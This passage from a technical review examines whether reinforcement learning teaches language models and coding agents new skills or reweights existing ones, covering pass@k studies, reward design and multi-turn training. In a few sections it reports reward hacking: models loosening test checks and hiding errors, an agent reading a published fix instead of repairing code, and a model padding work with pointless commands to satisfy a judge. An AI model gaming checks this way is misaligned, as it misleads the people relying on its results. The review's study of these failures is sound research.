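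The team then added the strengthened components to the base model's activity by hand. This raised the base model's score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% that RL achieved. But these scores counted an answer only if the model put it inside a particular marker. When the team ignored the marker, the base model was right 27.5% of the time and the RL model 30.8%, so RL had mostly taught the model to format answers it could already work out.

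The team restarted training from the point where progress had levelled off and ran 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Accuracy, ignoring format, rose further, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Similar scores in the study have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the size of the gain is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the longer run drew on solutions the model already had, because the test with 29 problems used a different model.

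Du and colleagues also gave a base model a few worked examples in its prompt, which draws out abilities without any training.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Base model, with examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| RL model, no examples | 76.0 | 61.4 |

On GSM8K, the examples did nearly as much as RL. On MATH-500, which is harder, they recovered only about a third of the gain.

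Zhang and colleagues found that the RL model's choices at about 4% of positions produced most of its gain on AIME. They also tried to reproduce that gain by sharpening the base model, sampling whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, which makes likely responses even likelier. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement, though the sampling method had trouble finishing long responses.

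This result is evidence against the idea that RL merely makes a model more confident. It isn't evidence against the broader idea that RL selects among responses the model could already produce, because RL selects for correctness, and on hard problems the correct responses may not be the most likely ones.

The RL model had also learned where to use its new habits, such as writing "Wait" before checking its work. When the team forced the base model to write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule, its AIME score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

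With 256 attempts per problem, the base and RL models solved almost the same share of the AIME problems, 61.6% and 61.4%. By Yue and colleagues' test, RL had added nothing. But the base model solved 67.5% when it used the RL model's tokens at the few positions where the two models' top choices differed. That is a statistically clear improvement over the RL model, though the gain over the ordinary base model could be chance. The RL model seems to have learned useful decisions but lost variety, and its score with 256 attempts shows only the combined effect. Zhang and colleagues add that these results don't prove that RL created lines of reasoning the base model couldn't produce.

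### Combining known skills

To show that a procedure is new, researchers need to know what the model saw before RL. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore trained a small network from scratch on an invented grammar. Its training text applied one rule at a time. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". RL then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

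The pretrained network failed all 16 test problems at each of the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It did so by merging rules, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a", a kind of step that never appeared in its training text. Merged steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single-rule steps around iteration 12,500. A KL penalty toward the frozen pretrained network, with a coefficient of 0.001, didn't prevent this.

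The team compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains by imitation on its own successful attempts. That method improved faster at first and then levelled off, because it also copied invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in successful attempts. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem. If a group of $G$ rollouts has $n$ successes, and some pattern appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, the direction of GRPO's push on the pattern depends on

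$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

In a group with two successes and two failures, an invalid shortcut that appears in one success and both failures has a score of 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, while rejection fine-tuning reinforces it.

Pretraining still mattered a great deal, because the network needed some training on carrying out a reduction before RL could compress it. RL reliably produced merged steps only when the pretraining text contained runs of consecutive shortening steps. When the text had just as many shortening steps but fewer of them were consecutive, merged steps largely failed to develop.

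Abdulsalam and colleagues then tried a similar task with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time, then trained it with RL to finish within 128 tokens. At four levels where the gate-by-gate solution didn't fit that limit, the RL model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The fine-tuned model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Two shortcuts that had been required during RL worked in all 42 test circuits where they applied, with new variable names each time. A closely related shortcut that training had never required worked in seven of nine circuits, and a structurally different one worked in none of 11.

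This is the best evidence that RL can build a procedure the starting model practically never used, but the difficulty came from the token limit. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, and it might have solved many of the others with more tokens. RL taught it to compress a method it already knew, which is a smaller gain than learning to solve a kind of problem it couldn't solve at all.

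Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an unfamiliar arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Fine-tuning showed the model how to work forward through the operations, how to work backward from the result, or both. RL then used longer problems, with these scores on similar ones:

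| Strategies taught before RL | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 |

The model taught both strategies learned within about 40 steps of RL to match each problem with the strategy that suited it. With RL, the model taught only the backward strategy improved from 38.9% to 96.0% at finding starting numbers, but it made no progress on calculating results and never discovered the forward strategy.

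The team also tested problems that chained several smaller ones together. When fine-tuning had included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without any chains in fine-tuning, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with an earlier experiment in which RL did teach a model to combine skills.

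The disagreement with Abdulsalam and colleagues is smaller than it seems, since both teams found that RL needs some earlier example of one step following another. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained for only 500 to 1,000 steps, and a run that short on the invented grammar would have ended well before merged steps began to spread. Most of the grammar problems were easy enough to solve one rule at a time, so the network kept earning rewards while it developed shortcuts. This matters because a model that faces only long chains and always fails gets no reward to learn from.

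### Acquiring new skills

That last obstacle is the main reason to doubt that RL alone supplies missing skills. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found problems just beyond each model's reach by sampling it 256 times per problem. Before each of three rounds of RL, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems. They then chose RL problems to suit what the model could now solve.

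Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points relative to the starting models, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Because the new method also changed which problems the models trained on, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's solutions. Still, the ideas the starting models lacked probably came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

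Alternating distillation with RL can therefore give a model abilities its original base model lacked, even if RL only strengthens what each round of distillation adds.

### Scale and training length

The studies with the clearest evidence about new procedures used small models and artificial tasks.

| Study | Models | Length of RL | Claim with most support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion parameters in mathematics | 832 steps for one of the code models | Reweighting |
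| Du and colleagues | Mainly 1.5 billion | 600 steps, and 2,000 more in a longer run | Reweighting, plus a modest gain of unclear origin |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly 4 billion | 460 steps | Better choices at a few positions |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | A 12-layer network, and Qwen3-4B | Over 12,500 iterations for the small network | Combining |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 500 to 1,000 steps | Reweighting, and extending combinations already taught |
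| Cai and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | Three rounds | Acquiring, with a teacher's help |

The evidence that RL selects among behaviours learned from text is strongest for runs of a few hundred steps on mathematics. Longer training gives a model more time to combine skills, which took thousands of iterations in the invented grammar. ProRL is the closest test with a language model on ordinary problems, and over its 3,000 steps the model gained the ability to solve far fewer problems than it lost. These experiments are all much smaller in scale than the largest commercial models, so they can't show how much those models combine existing skills or acquire new ones.

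These recipes also train models to produce a single answer from what the models already know. Yue and colleagues suggested that RL may have failed to teach reasoning the base model lacked partly because the models never interacted with an environment over many turns, which could have given them experience they couldn't generate alone.

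## How does training in multi-turn environments work?

RL on agent tasks uses much the same algorithms as RL on mathematics, but the model acts many times before it receives a reward, and each action changes what it sees next. This makes it hard to tell which actions led to the reward. Developers have responded with more detailed feedback, but that feedback can also reward the wrong actions.

### One episode of a coding task

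Suppose a shop's website crashes when it calculates the average rating of a product that nobody has rated. The model receives a description of the bug and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer with a copy of the code. The model has two tools, a command line and a file editor. DeepSeek gives coding agents the same two tools when it tests DeepSeek-V4.

On its first turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command that searches the code for "rating". The sandbox runs the command and returns a list of files, which the training system adds to the model's context. The model then opens the most likely file and edits the function to return zero for unrated products. When it runs the project's tests, one fails because the website now sorts unrated products below badly rated ones. The model reads the sorting code, changes the function to return "no rating" instead, reruns the tests and ends the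 episode.

The training system now runs the final tests. Some of them failed on the original code and should pass after the repair, while others already passed and should still pass. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The model attempts the same task several times in separate sandboxes, and GRPO compares the attempts as it did in the arithmetic example.

Developers build many such tasks from pull requests, which are code changes that programmers propose to a project. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe an automated pipeline that produced 21,336 usable tasks from about 450,000 pull requests. Companies also buy copies of websites for agents to practise on. Kourabi and Patel report that these usually cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

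### Which words the model trains on

The update adjusts what the model writes but doesn't train it to predict the tool results. To see why, let $h_t$ be everything in the context at turn $t$, $a_t$ what the model writes, and $o_t$ the result that comes back. The log-probability of the whole episode is

$$\ln P=\sum_t\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_t\ln P_{\mathrm{env}}(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The second sum depends on the sandbox, not the model's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. In practice, the training software gives the tokens in tool results a weight of zero in the loss. Standard GRPO gives the same score to every token the model wrote during the episode, as *Self-Credit* (2026) describes.

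Some researchers deliberately train on feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) combines RL with training the model to predict written comments on its work. Even with the usual masking, some outside text can influence the weights. If the model quotes an error message in its reasoning, the quotation is part of its own output, so training on a successful episode makes the model more likely to produce that text again.

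The tool results also put the model in situations that its own actions created. In the example, the failing test exists only because of the model's first edit. Over a long episode, even rare situations become likely. If each turn has a 1% chance of leading to an unusual situation, 63% of 100-turn episodes will include at least one such turn. That rises to 92% for episodes with 249 turns, the median for Microsoft AI's software tasks.

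Early decisions can also stay in the context for a long time. DeepSeek-V3.2 discarded the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrived, but *DeepSeek-V4* keeps all of it when the model is using tools, so a mistaken belief from the second turn may still be there on the 200th turn.

This is partly an advantage, because a model needs practice with its own mistakes to learn to recover from them. RL gives it that practice, whereas supervised training on another model's transcripts shows it the situations that the other model got into.

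### Hundreds of thousands of sandboxes

Running these episodes takes a lot of ordinary computing in addition to the GPUs. One cluster of DeepSeek's sandbox platform manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, ranging from quick function calls to full virtual machines that can run any operating system. In DeepSeek's own tests, coding and search agents can take up to 500 steps and use a context of 512,000 tokens.

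The platform logs every command and its result. If a more urgent job interrupts training, DeepSeek can resume an episode from the log without rerunning its commands, which matters for commands that would do damage if they ran twice. DeepSeek also saves each token as the model generates it. Restarting interrupted responses from scratch would make short ones more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write shorter responses for reasons unrelated to the task.

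### Assigning credit over hundreds of turns

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) divides the credit-assignment problem into deciding how much credit each action deserves and how to spread that credit over the action's tokens. Standard GRPO does neither and gives every token in an episode the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, cites a software benchmark where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an episode fails because of one bad command on turn 3, GRPO gives dozens of sensible later actions the same penalty as the bad command.

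These errors average out over enough episodes, but that can take a lot of episodes. Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%. The difference would be only twice its standard error after 5,000 episodes with the action and 5,000 without it. Developers usually compare 8 to 32 attempts at a task.

With a pass-or-fail outcome, the model gets no reward for merely appearing to make progress. But tests can miss a requirement or reject a valid solution, so Xiaomi has an agent attempt each coding task four times and a second agent look for test results that don't match its own judgement of the work. Tests also don't show how the model found the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that was supposed to repair an old version of a program but instead installed a newer release and read the published fix.

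Rewarding a model for reaching milestones provides a training signal even when every attempt fails. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had a model plan its work in stages, then used programs and a language model judge to check whether each stage had met its goal. A step in a failed attempt scores −0.8 if its stage succeeded and −1.2 if it didn't. In a successful attempt, it scores 1.5 or 0.5, respectively. The method compares steps from the same kind of stage across attempts, and uses these scores only when none of the attempts passed or at least 75% did.

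On one difficult task, three successive versions of the model failed, but the share of stages they completed rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The fourth version solved the task. A pass-or-fail reward would have been the same for all three failed versions.

The judge also gave the model something new to exploit. Wang and colleagues penalized empty or repeated commands. When they removed the penalty, the model learned to run pointless commands that satisfied the judge, and repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the starting model. After 30 training steps, the model solved 49.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, without the penalty and 56.0% with it.

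A learned critic is a network that estimates the chance of eventual success from the current position. If its estimate rises from 30% to 60% when the agent finds the faulty file, that action gets a credit of 0.3. The credits for an episode add up to the final reward minus the critic's first estimate, so padding an episode with empty turns can't raise the total. But the critic can still credit an action that only looks promising and penalize a later one when the episode fails. Zhang notes that accurate critics are very hard to train on texts thousands of tokens long.

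Other methods score each step and add up the scores, which lets a model collect credit for safe but useless steps. One remedy in Zhang's survey is to value a position by its worst future step instead of the sum. *VETTA* (2026) assigns credit to individual words as well as turns. In a simulated household task, the agent walked to a desk, picked up a book and switched on a lamp, and the three turns received scores of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. In the second turn, the word "take" scored slightly higher than the turn itself, and "from" scored lower.

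Developers could measure an action's effect more directly by returning to the moment before it and trying a different action. Zhang points out that this requires restoring the sandbox to the same state as well as giving the model the same transcript, because files or running programs may differ in ways the transcript doesn't show.

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging work that tests can't check, such as a written report. For these tasks, DeepSeek now has the policy judge the work against a rubric, instead of training a separate reward model to score it. RL trains the policy to do the tasks and to judge the results at the same time. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and needs few human labels. However, the judge has the same weights as the policy, so it probably has the same blind spots and could reward errors it doesn't recognise.

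Xiaomi combines rubrics with tests. For coding tasks that the model usually passes, an agent studies several earlier attempts and writes two rubrics, one for the quality of the solution and one for working habits. The reward is the test result multiplied by the two rubric scores. A solution that passes the tests and scores 0.8 and 0.5 on the rubrics gets a reward of 0.4, while one that fails the tests gets zero whatever its rubric scores.

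For its other coding tasks, Xiaomi uses the rankings from the grader described earlier to move credit toward the better passing attempts. If $A_i$ is a passing attempt's original score and $f_i$ is a quality factor between 0 and 1, the new score is

$$A_i'=\frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j f_jA_j}\,f_iA_i,$$

with both sums over the passing attempts. Suppose two of four attempts pass, so each starts with +0.5, and the grader gives them quality factors of 1 and 0.5. Their scores become 0.67 and 0.33, and the total stays the same. Without this grader, Xiaomi's models increasingly hid errors and loosened checks in the code to get through the tests. With it, they tended to write smaller and more precise changes. The grader can still be wrong about quality, and a score for working habits could reward a show of checking.

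**Written feedback.** A failed program often returns an error message that explains what went wrong, and a pass-or-fail reward throws this away. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message to assign credit to each token. The model first writes an answer $y$ to a problem $x$. The method then adds the feedback $f$ to the context and recalculates the probability of each token in that answer. A token's score is

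$$\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9 before seeing the error message and 0.09 afterwards, the token scores −2.3. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect score about zero. On a set of programming problems, the method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Each of these problems needed a single answer rather than a long episode. The method also relies on the model to interpret the feedback correctly, so a misleading or misread message would penalise the wrong tokens.

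### An open recipe for long tasks

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete recipe that is small enough to follow in detail. The agent plans trips using six tools that look up cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation in a local database. A plan succeeds only if it meets all the user's requirements, such as a budget, and follows common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant.

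Training began with a cold start, which is supervised training on example transcripts before RL. A larger DeepSeek model attempted 5,000 requests, and the team kept 1,198 successful transcripts. These averaged 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens. RL then made five passes through 1,000 new requests, with eight attempts at each request per pass, for about 40,000 episodes. Each episode could use up to 60 tool calls and 30,000 tokens. RL used no KL penalty and took 368 GPU-hours for the largest model.

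The team compared four rewards. The pass-or-fail reward gave credit only for complete success. The "by category" reward also gave credit for meeting every user requirement or following every common-sense rule, and the detailed reward added partial credit within each category. The staged reward moved from detailed to pass-or-fail during training. The last column shows the largest model's average on seven sets of factual questions unrelated to travel.

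| Training | 1.5B model, trips (%) | 3B model, trips (%) | 7B model, trips (%) | 7B model, factual questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 18.1 |
| After cold start | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| RL, success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| RL, by category | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| RL, detailed | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| RL, staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

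Wu and colleagues conclude that rewarding success alone is never the best choice, but the differences are small. The success-only reward scored 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best reward, depending on model size, and each trip score has a margin of error of about 3 points from the 1,000 test requests alone. The detailed reward had a clearer effect on factual questions, where it lowered the 7B model's score by 5.2 points from its level after the cold start.

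The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of reward. The 3B model trained only on hard requests succeeded on 25.9% of trips, about half the score of the one trained on a mixture of difficulties, because it rarely completed a plan that could earn the full reward. Training still worked when up to 5% of tool calls failed at random, but the model did noticeably worse at 10%.

### More information, and less familiar situations

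A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per episode, but more detailed feedback can supply more. Ranking eight passing attempts can add about 15 bits to a group's results, and a 30-token error message could carry a few hundred. Even at 500 bits per episode, though, the roughly 750,000 episodes of Xiaomi's RL run would supply about 47 megabytes, far less than the terabytes from pretraining. Also, when the model grades its own attempts, or processes them again with an error message in context, much of the signal comes from what it has already learned.

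The trip planner is another example of a large change in performance from little information. The success-only reward supplied at most 5 kilobytes of information over 40,000 episodes, yet the 7B model's success rate tripled.

The small-update argument is harder to defend in unfamiliar situations. RL can still reinforce only what the model produces, but the argument also assumes that what it produces comes from human text. Pretraining data includes many debugging sessions and error logs, so the first few turns of a coding task probably look familiar. After 200 turns, the context is a long record of one model's decisions and their results, and the pretrained model may have read little like it. Its possible next actions are then extrapolations, like the silence that Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to exploit, and RL selects among them.

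Most of the low KL divergences in earlier sections were measured on single answers to short prompts, so they can't establish how far an agent has moved from its starting model. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two models in the contexts that the agent's own long episodes create.

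## Do agents learn behaviour that pretraining text lacks?

Agents trained with RL can solve tasks that their starting models fail in dozens of attempts, and this seems to be more common for agent tasks than for single answers to mathematics problems. Some of what agents learn, such as compressing their own history, has few direct examples in human writing. But the evidence mostly shows that RL makes agents more reliable at long sequences of actions that were already plausible outputs of the starting model. The evidence is also about what agents can do, while the small-update argument depends on what they are inclined to do.

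### What people leave out of their writing

A programmer who fixes a bug usually publishes the finished code and a short description. The searches that found nothing, the mistaken first theory and the failed tests mostly go unrecorded. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a recipe for training coding agents, notes that a pull request shows which files changed but not how the developer found them or how test results shaped later revisions. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, likewise describe a code repository as the end state of a process, with the planning and debugging left out.

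*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining data usually contains almost no agent interactions. Base models also typically train on passages of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a repository or commit history can run to hundreds of thousands, so a model sees such records only in pieces.

Some agent behaviour has no example in what people wrote before language models. An agent that is running out of context, for instance, has to decide which parts of its history to keep. Other agents direct sub-agents, and nobody has written from experience about delegating work to copies of themselves, although people have written a great deal about delegating it to colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes how Moonshot used RL to train Kimi K2.5 to coordinate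 up to 100 sub-agents. Creating a sub-agent was one of the actions the model could choose.

### What text does contain

Much of the behaviour that agents learn already appears in pretraining text, though it is spread across documents by different people. Manuals explain how to use tools, and a forum thread in which three suggestions fail and the fourth works shows failure and recovery. Singhal and colleagues gathered 12.1 million pull requests, many with review discussions and linked issues, along with commit histories and build logs.

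Real agent transcripts are now public too. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collects 635,886 sessions from 40,565 GitHub repositories, with 28.5 million tool calls. It includes failed sessions, as well as sessions in which the agent delegated work to sub-agents or managed a memory. The earliest session dates from May 2025, so these transcripts can't have influenced older models. Newer models may not have been trained on them either, because Richards and colleagues had to fetch the logs through a programming interface that an ordinary web crawler wouldn't use.

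Developers also generate transcripts and add them to the training data before RL begins. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a base model whose pretraining included 134 billion tokens of agent data, about 1% of the total. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports 70 billion tokens of coding data for agents, some of it from failed attempts. But *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that suitable transcripts are scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks, and its developers built more than a million new task instances to get more transcripts.

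Singhal and colleagues tested whether natural records are enough. They gave a Nemotron base model 100 billion tokens of extra training, either on natural records alone or on a mixture that also included agent transcripts. They then gave each version the same supervised fine-tuning, which was 100 billion tokens long and mostly for agent tasks.

| Extra training before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
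|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Natural records only | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Natural records and agent transcripts | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

The transcripts produced most of the gain, which supports the view that natural records lack something agents need. The differences are modest, but the fine-tuning had already given every version plenty of agent data, so the test probably understates what the transcripts contribute.

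Zeng and colleagues tried to restore the missing process by having a language model invent the planning, file reading and delegation that might have produced each of about 300,000 real repositories. On tests of long-context understanding, models trained on the best version of these reconstructions scored only 0.2 to 1.7 points higher than models trained on the same repositories as plain code.

These additions make the third premise of the small-update argument harder to interpret. If a base model was trained on billions of tokens of agent transcripts, RL may well be selecting among behaviours the model learned from text. But other models generated much of that text, so the behaviours may not come from people.

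### KARL's two attempts against sixteen

*KARL* (2026) describes a Databricks agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. Its starting model was GLM 4.5 Air, which had already been post-trained. Databricks trained one version to write reports on biomedical questions, scoring each report by how many of the expected facts it contained. Three rounds of RL raised the average score from 66.0 to 85.0. The trained model's average on one attempt matched the starting model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the starting model's best of 16.

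Databricks tested too few attempts to support its conclusion that RL taught the model to solve problems it previously couldn't. Suppose a starting model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, and RL raises this to 50% without adding any new kind of solution. The trained model would then solve a problem within two attempts 75% of the time, while the starting model would solve it within 16 attempts only 56% of the time. Within 100 attempts, however, the starting model would reach 99%, much as base models caught up in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

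The team also tracked questions from a harder search task. Training excluded those that the starting model had failed 16 times in a row, but the trained model solved 37.2% of them at least once. Luck could explain part of this. A model with a 3% chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts 61% of the time, and would succeed at least once in another 16 attempts 39% of the time. Giving the starting model a second set of attempts at these questions would show how much of the change came from RL.

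The results on context management are more informative. When the history of a search passes 150,000 characters, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. RL trained both the searches and the summaries, using the reward for the final answer. Databricks then had one model search while another wrote the summaries, and measured accuracy on the harder task.

| Model that searches | Summaries by starting model (%) | Summaries by trained model (%) |
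|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44 | 54 |
| Trained model | 46 | 57 |

Better summaries added 10 or 11 points, while better searching added only 2 or 3. With 230 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the searching may not have improved at all. Most of the gain therefore came from writing a kind of summary that has almost no direct precedent in human text, although summarising documents is a common skill. RL presumably taught the model which details a later search would need.

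### Varying attempts and turns

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied how far an agent could interact with its tools as well as how many attempts it had. Their measure, pass@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to $T$ turns. If $c_T$ of $n$ sampled attempts succeed, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{pass@}(k,T)=1-\frac{\binom{n-c_T}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

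With two successes in 64 attempts, for example, pass@(8,T) is about 24%.

The limit on turns matters because some questions need several searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who directed the film. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts don't help unless it already knows part of the answer or guesses.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once with SFT on expert transcripts. They then gave the models 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions of each type, with up to five searches per attempt, and counted how many questions the models solved at least once.

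| Type of question | Starting model | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searches | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On questions that needed dependent searches, the RL model did slightly worse with one attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It moved ahead at about four attempts and its lead then grew, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. The counts are small and come from one training run. A split as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives a split of ten to two, though, and one that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

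Zhai and colleagues say that training expands what the agent can do, but they attribute this to reweighting strategies the starting model already had. The two claims are compatible, because raising the success rate on a question from 0.5% to 5% increases the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts from 27% to 96%.

The RL model's successful attempts also looked fairly predictable under the starting model, especially the search queries. Both models stopped benefiting from extra searches after two, so RL hadn't taught longer chains of searching.

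This account may still hold even though 83.9% of the RL model's query sequences never appeared in the starting model's attempts at the same question. A sequence could count as new because of a small difference in wording. The starting model also wrote about 40 different sequences in 64 attempts, so another 64 attempts would have produced many that were missing from the first set.

### Better recovery without better moves

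The broadest comparison is *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (November 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to individual steps. They also tested models from two other families. The RL models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts rose, up to 128 in the main tests.

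The advantage depended on having enough turns. These are the shares of tasks that the smaller Qwen model solved within eight attempts, before and after GRPO:

| Task and full turn limit | Before RL, quarter of turns (%) | After RL, quarter of turns (%) | Before RL, all turns (%) | After RL, all turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating a grid, 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming, 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
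| Calling software tools, 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Querying a database, 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Some grid and tool tasks are impossible in a quarter of the turns. That can't explain the programming and database results, because a model could in principle solve any of those tasks in one turn. (PPO and GiGPO did keep an advantage on the grid task under the tight limit.)

The team compared the smaller model's next actions before and after RL in the same situations to find out what had improved. The RL model chose better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. When the team introduced a mistake just beforehand, it chose better in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of grid situations. It was also more likely to finish the task after a mistake, doing so in 38.5% of programming cases, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. The mistakes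 were artificial, such as a random wrong move, but the result fits the idea that agents learn from experience how to recover from mistakes, which people seldom write down.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the two models on an agent's own long episodes, which most work on KL divergence does not do. In command-line tasks, the starting model gave the RL model's individual actions nearly as high a probability as its own actions. But the small differences added up over a whole successful episode. The RL model gave its own episodes a log-probability about 228 nats higher than the starting model did, even though training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

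That figure is an imperfect estimate of KL divergence. The team's evaluations used sampling settings that favour likely tokens, which tends to exaggerate the gap when RL has made a model more confident. The starting model's successes were also 26 nats more likely under the RL model, whereas ordinary sampling would allow an average of at most about 3 nats for tasks the starting model solves 5% of the time. The total also includes the wording of the agent's reasoning, so changes of style could account for much of it. Even so, the figure suggests that an agent can look close to its starting model at each action but be far from it over an episode.

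### Why the studies disagree

The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the limits of agents' base models remain "largely unbreached", because a model learns only from its own attempts, chooses from a vast number of possible actions and seldom earns a reward.

Task length could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a task needs 20 correct actions in a row, and the starting model has a 70% chance of getting each one right. It completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so it has only a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If RL raises the chance for each action to 95%, the agent succeeds 36% of the time on a single attempt. The starting model would need about 550 attempts to match that. An experiment that stopped at 128 attempts would show RL ahead throughout, even though every correct action was already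 the starting model's most likely choice.

The same calculation explains why turn limits matter. An agent that gets better at correcting errors needs spare turns to correct them. A strict limit removes that advantage, so the agent's success depends only on the quality of its first choices, which RL may not have improved.

Learning a tool's format can also make a skill look new. *SERA* (2026) notes that a model that can't reliably produce valid tool calls can't work as a coding agent, whatever its other abilities. *ZGCM-1* (2026) therefore matched its training examples to the exact tool definitions and message formats the model would meet in use. If a starting model almost always fails because its commands are malformed, a little training can make it succeed often without teaching it much about the task. This may partly explain why a cold start helped the trip planner in the previous section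 so much.

All three experiments partly avoid that problem by starting from models that had already learned to follow instructions. GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been through post-training, and the Qwen3 models appear to be the post-trained releases too. But none of the experiments directly tests what was missing from pretraining text, because a behaviour absent from human writing could already have been present in the starting model.

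The answer depends on whether researchers count new actions, new sequences of actions or newly solved problems, and the results could differ even for a single agent. The RL agents' actions were mostly familiar to the starting model, but their exact sequences were often new. The one study that listed gains and losses found few newly solved problems.

### Skills and dispositions

These studies score agents on whether they find the answer, reach the goal or pass the tests, so they measure skills rather than dispositions (what a model tends to do when it has several options).

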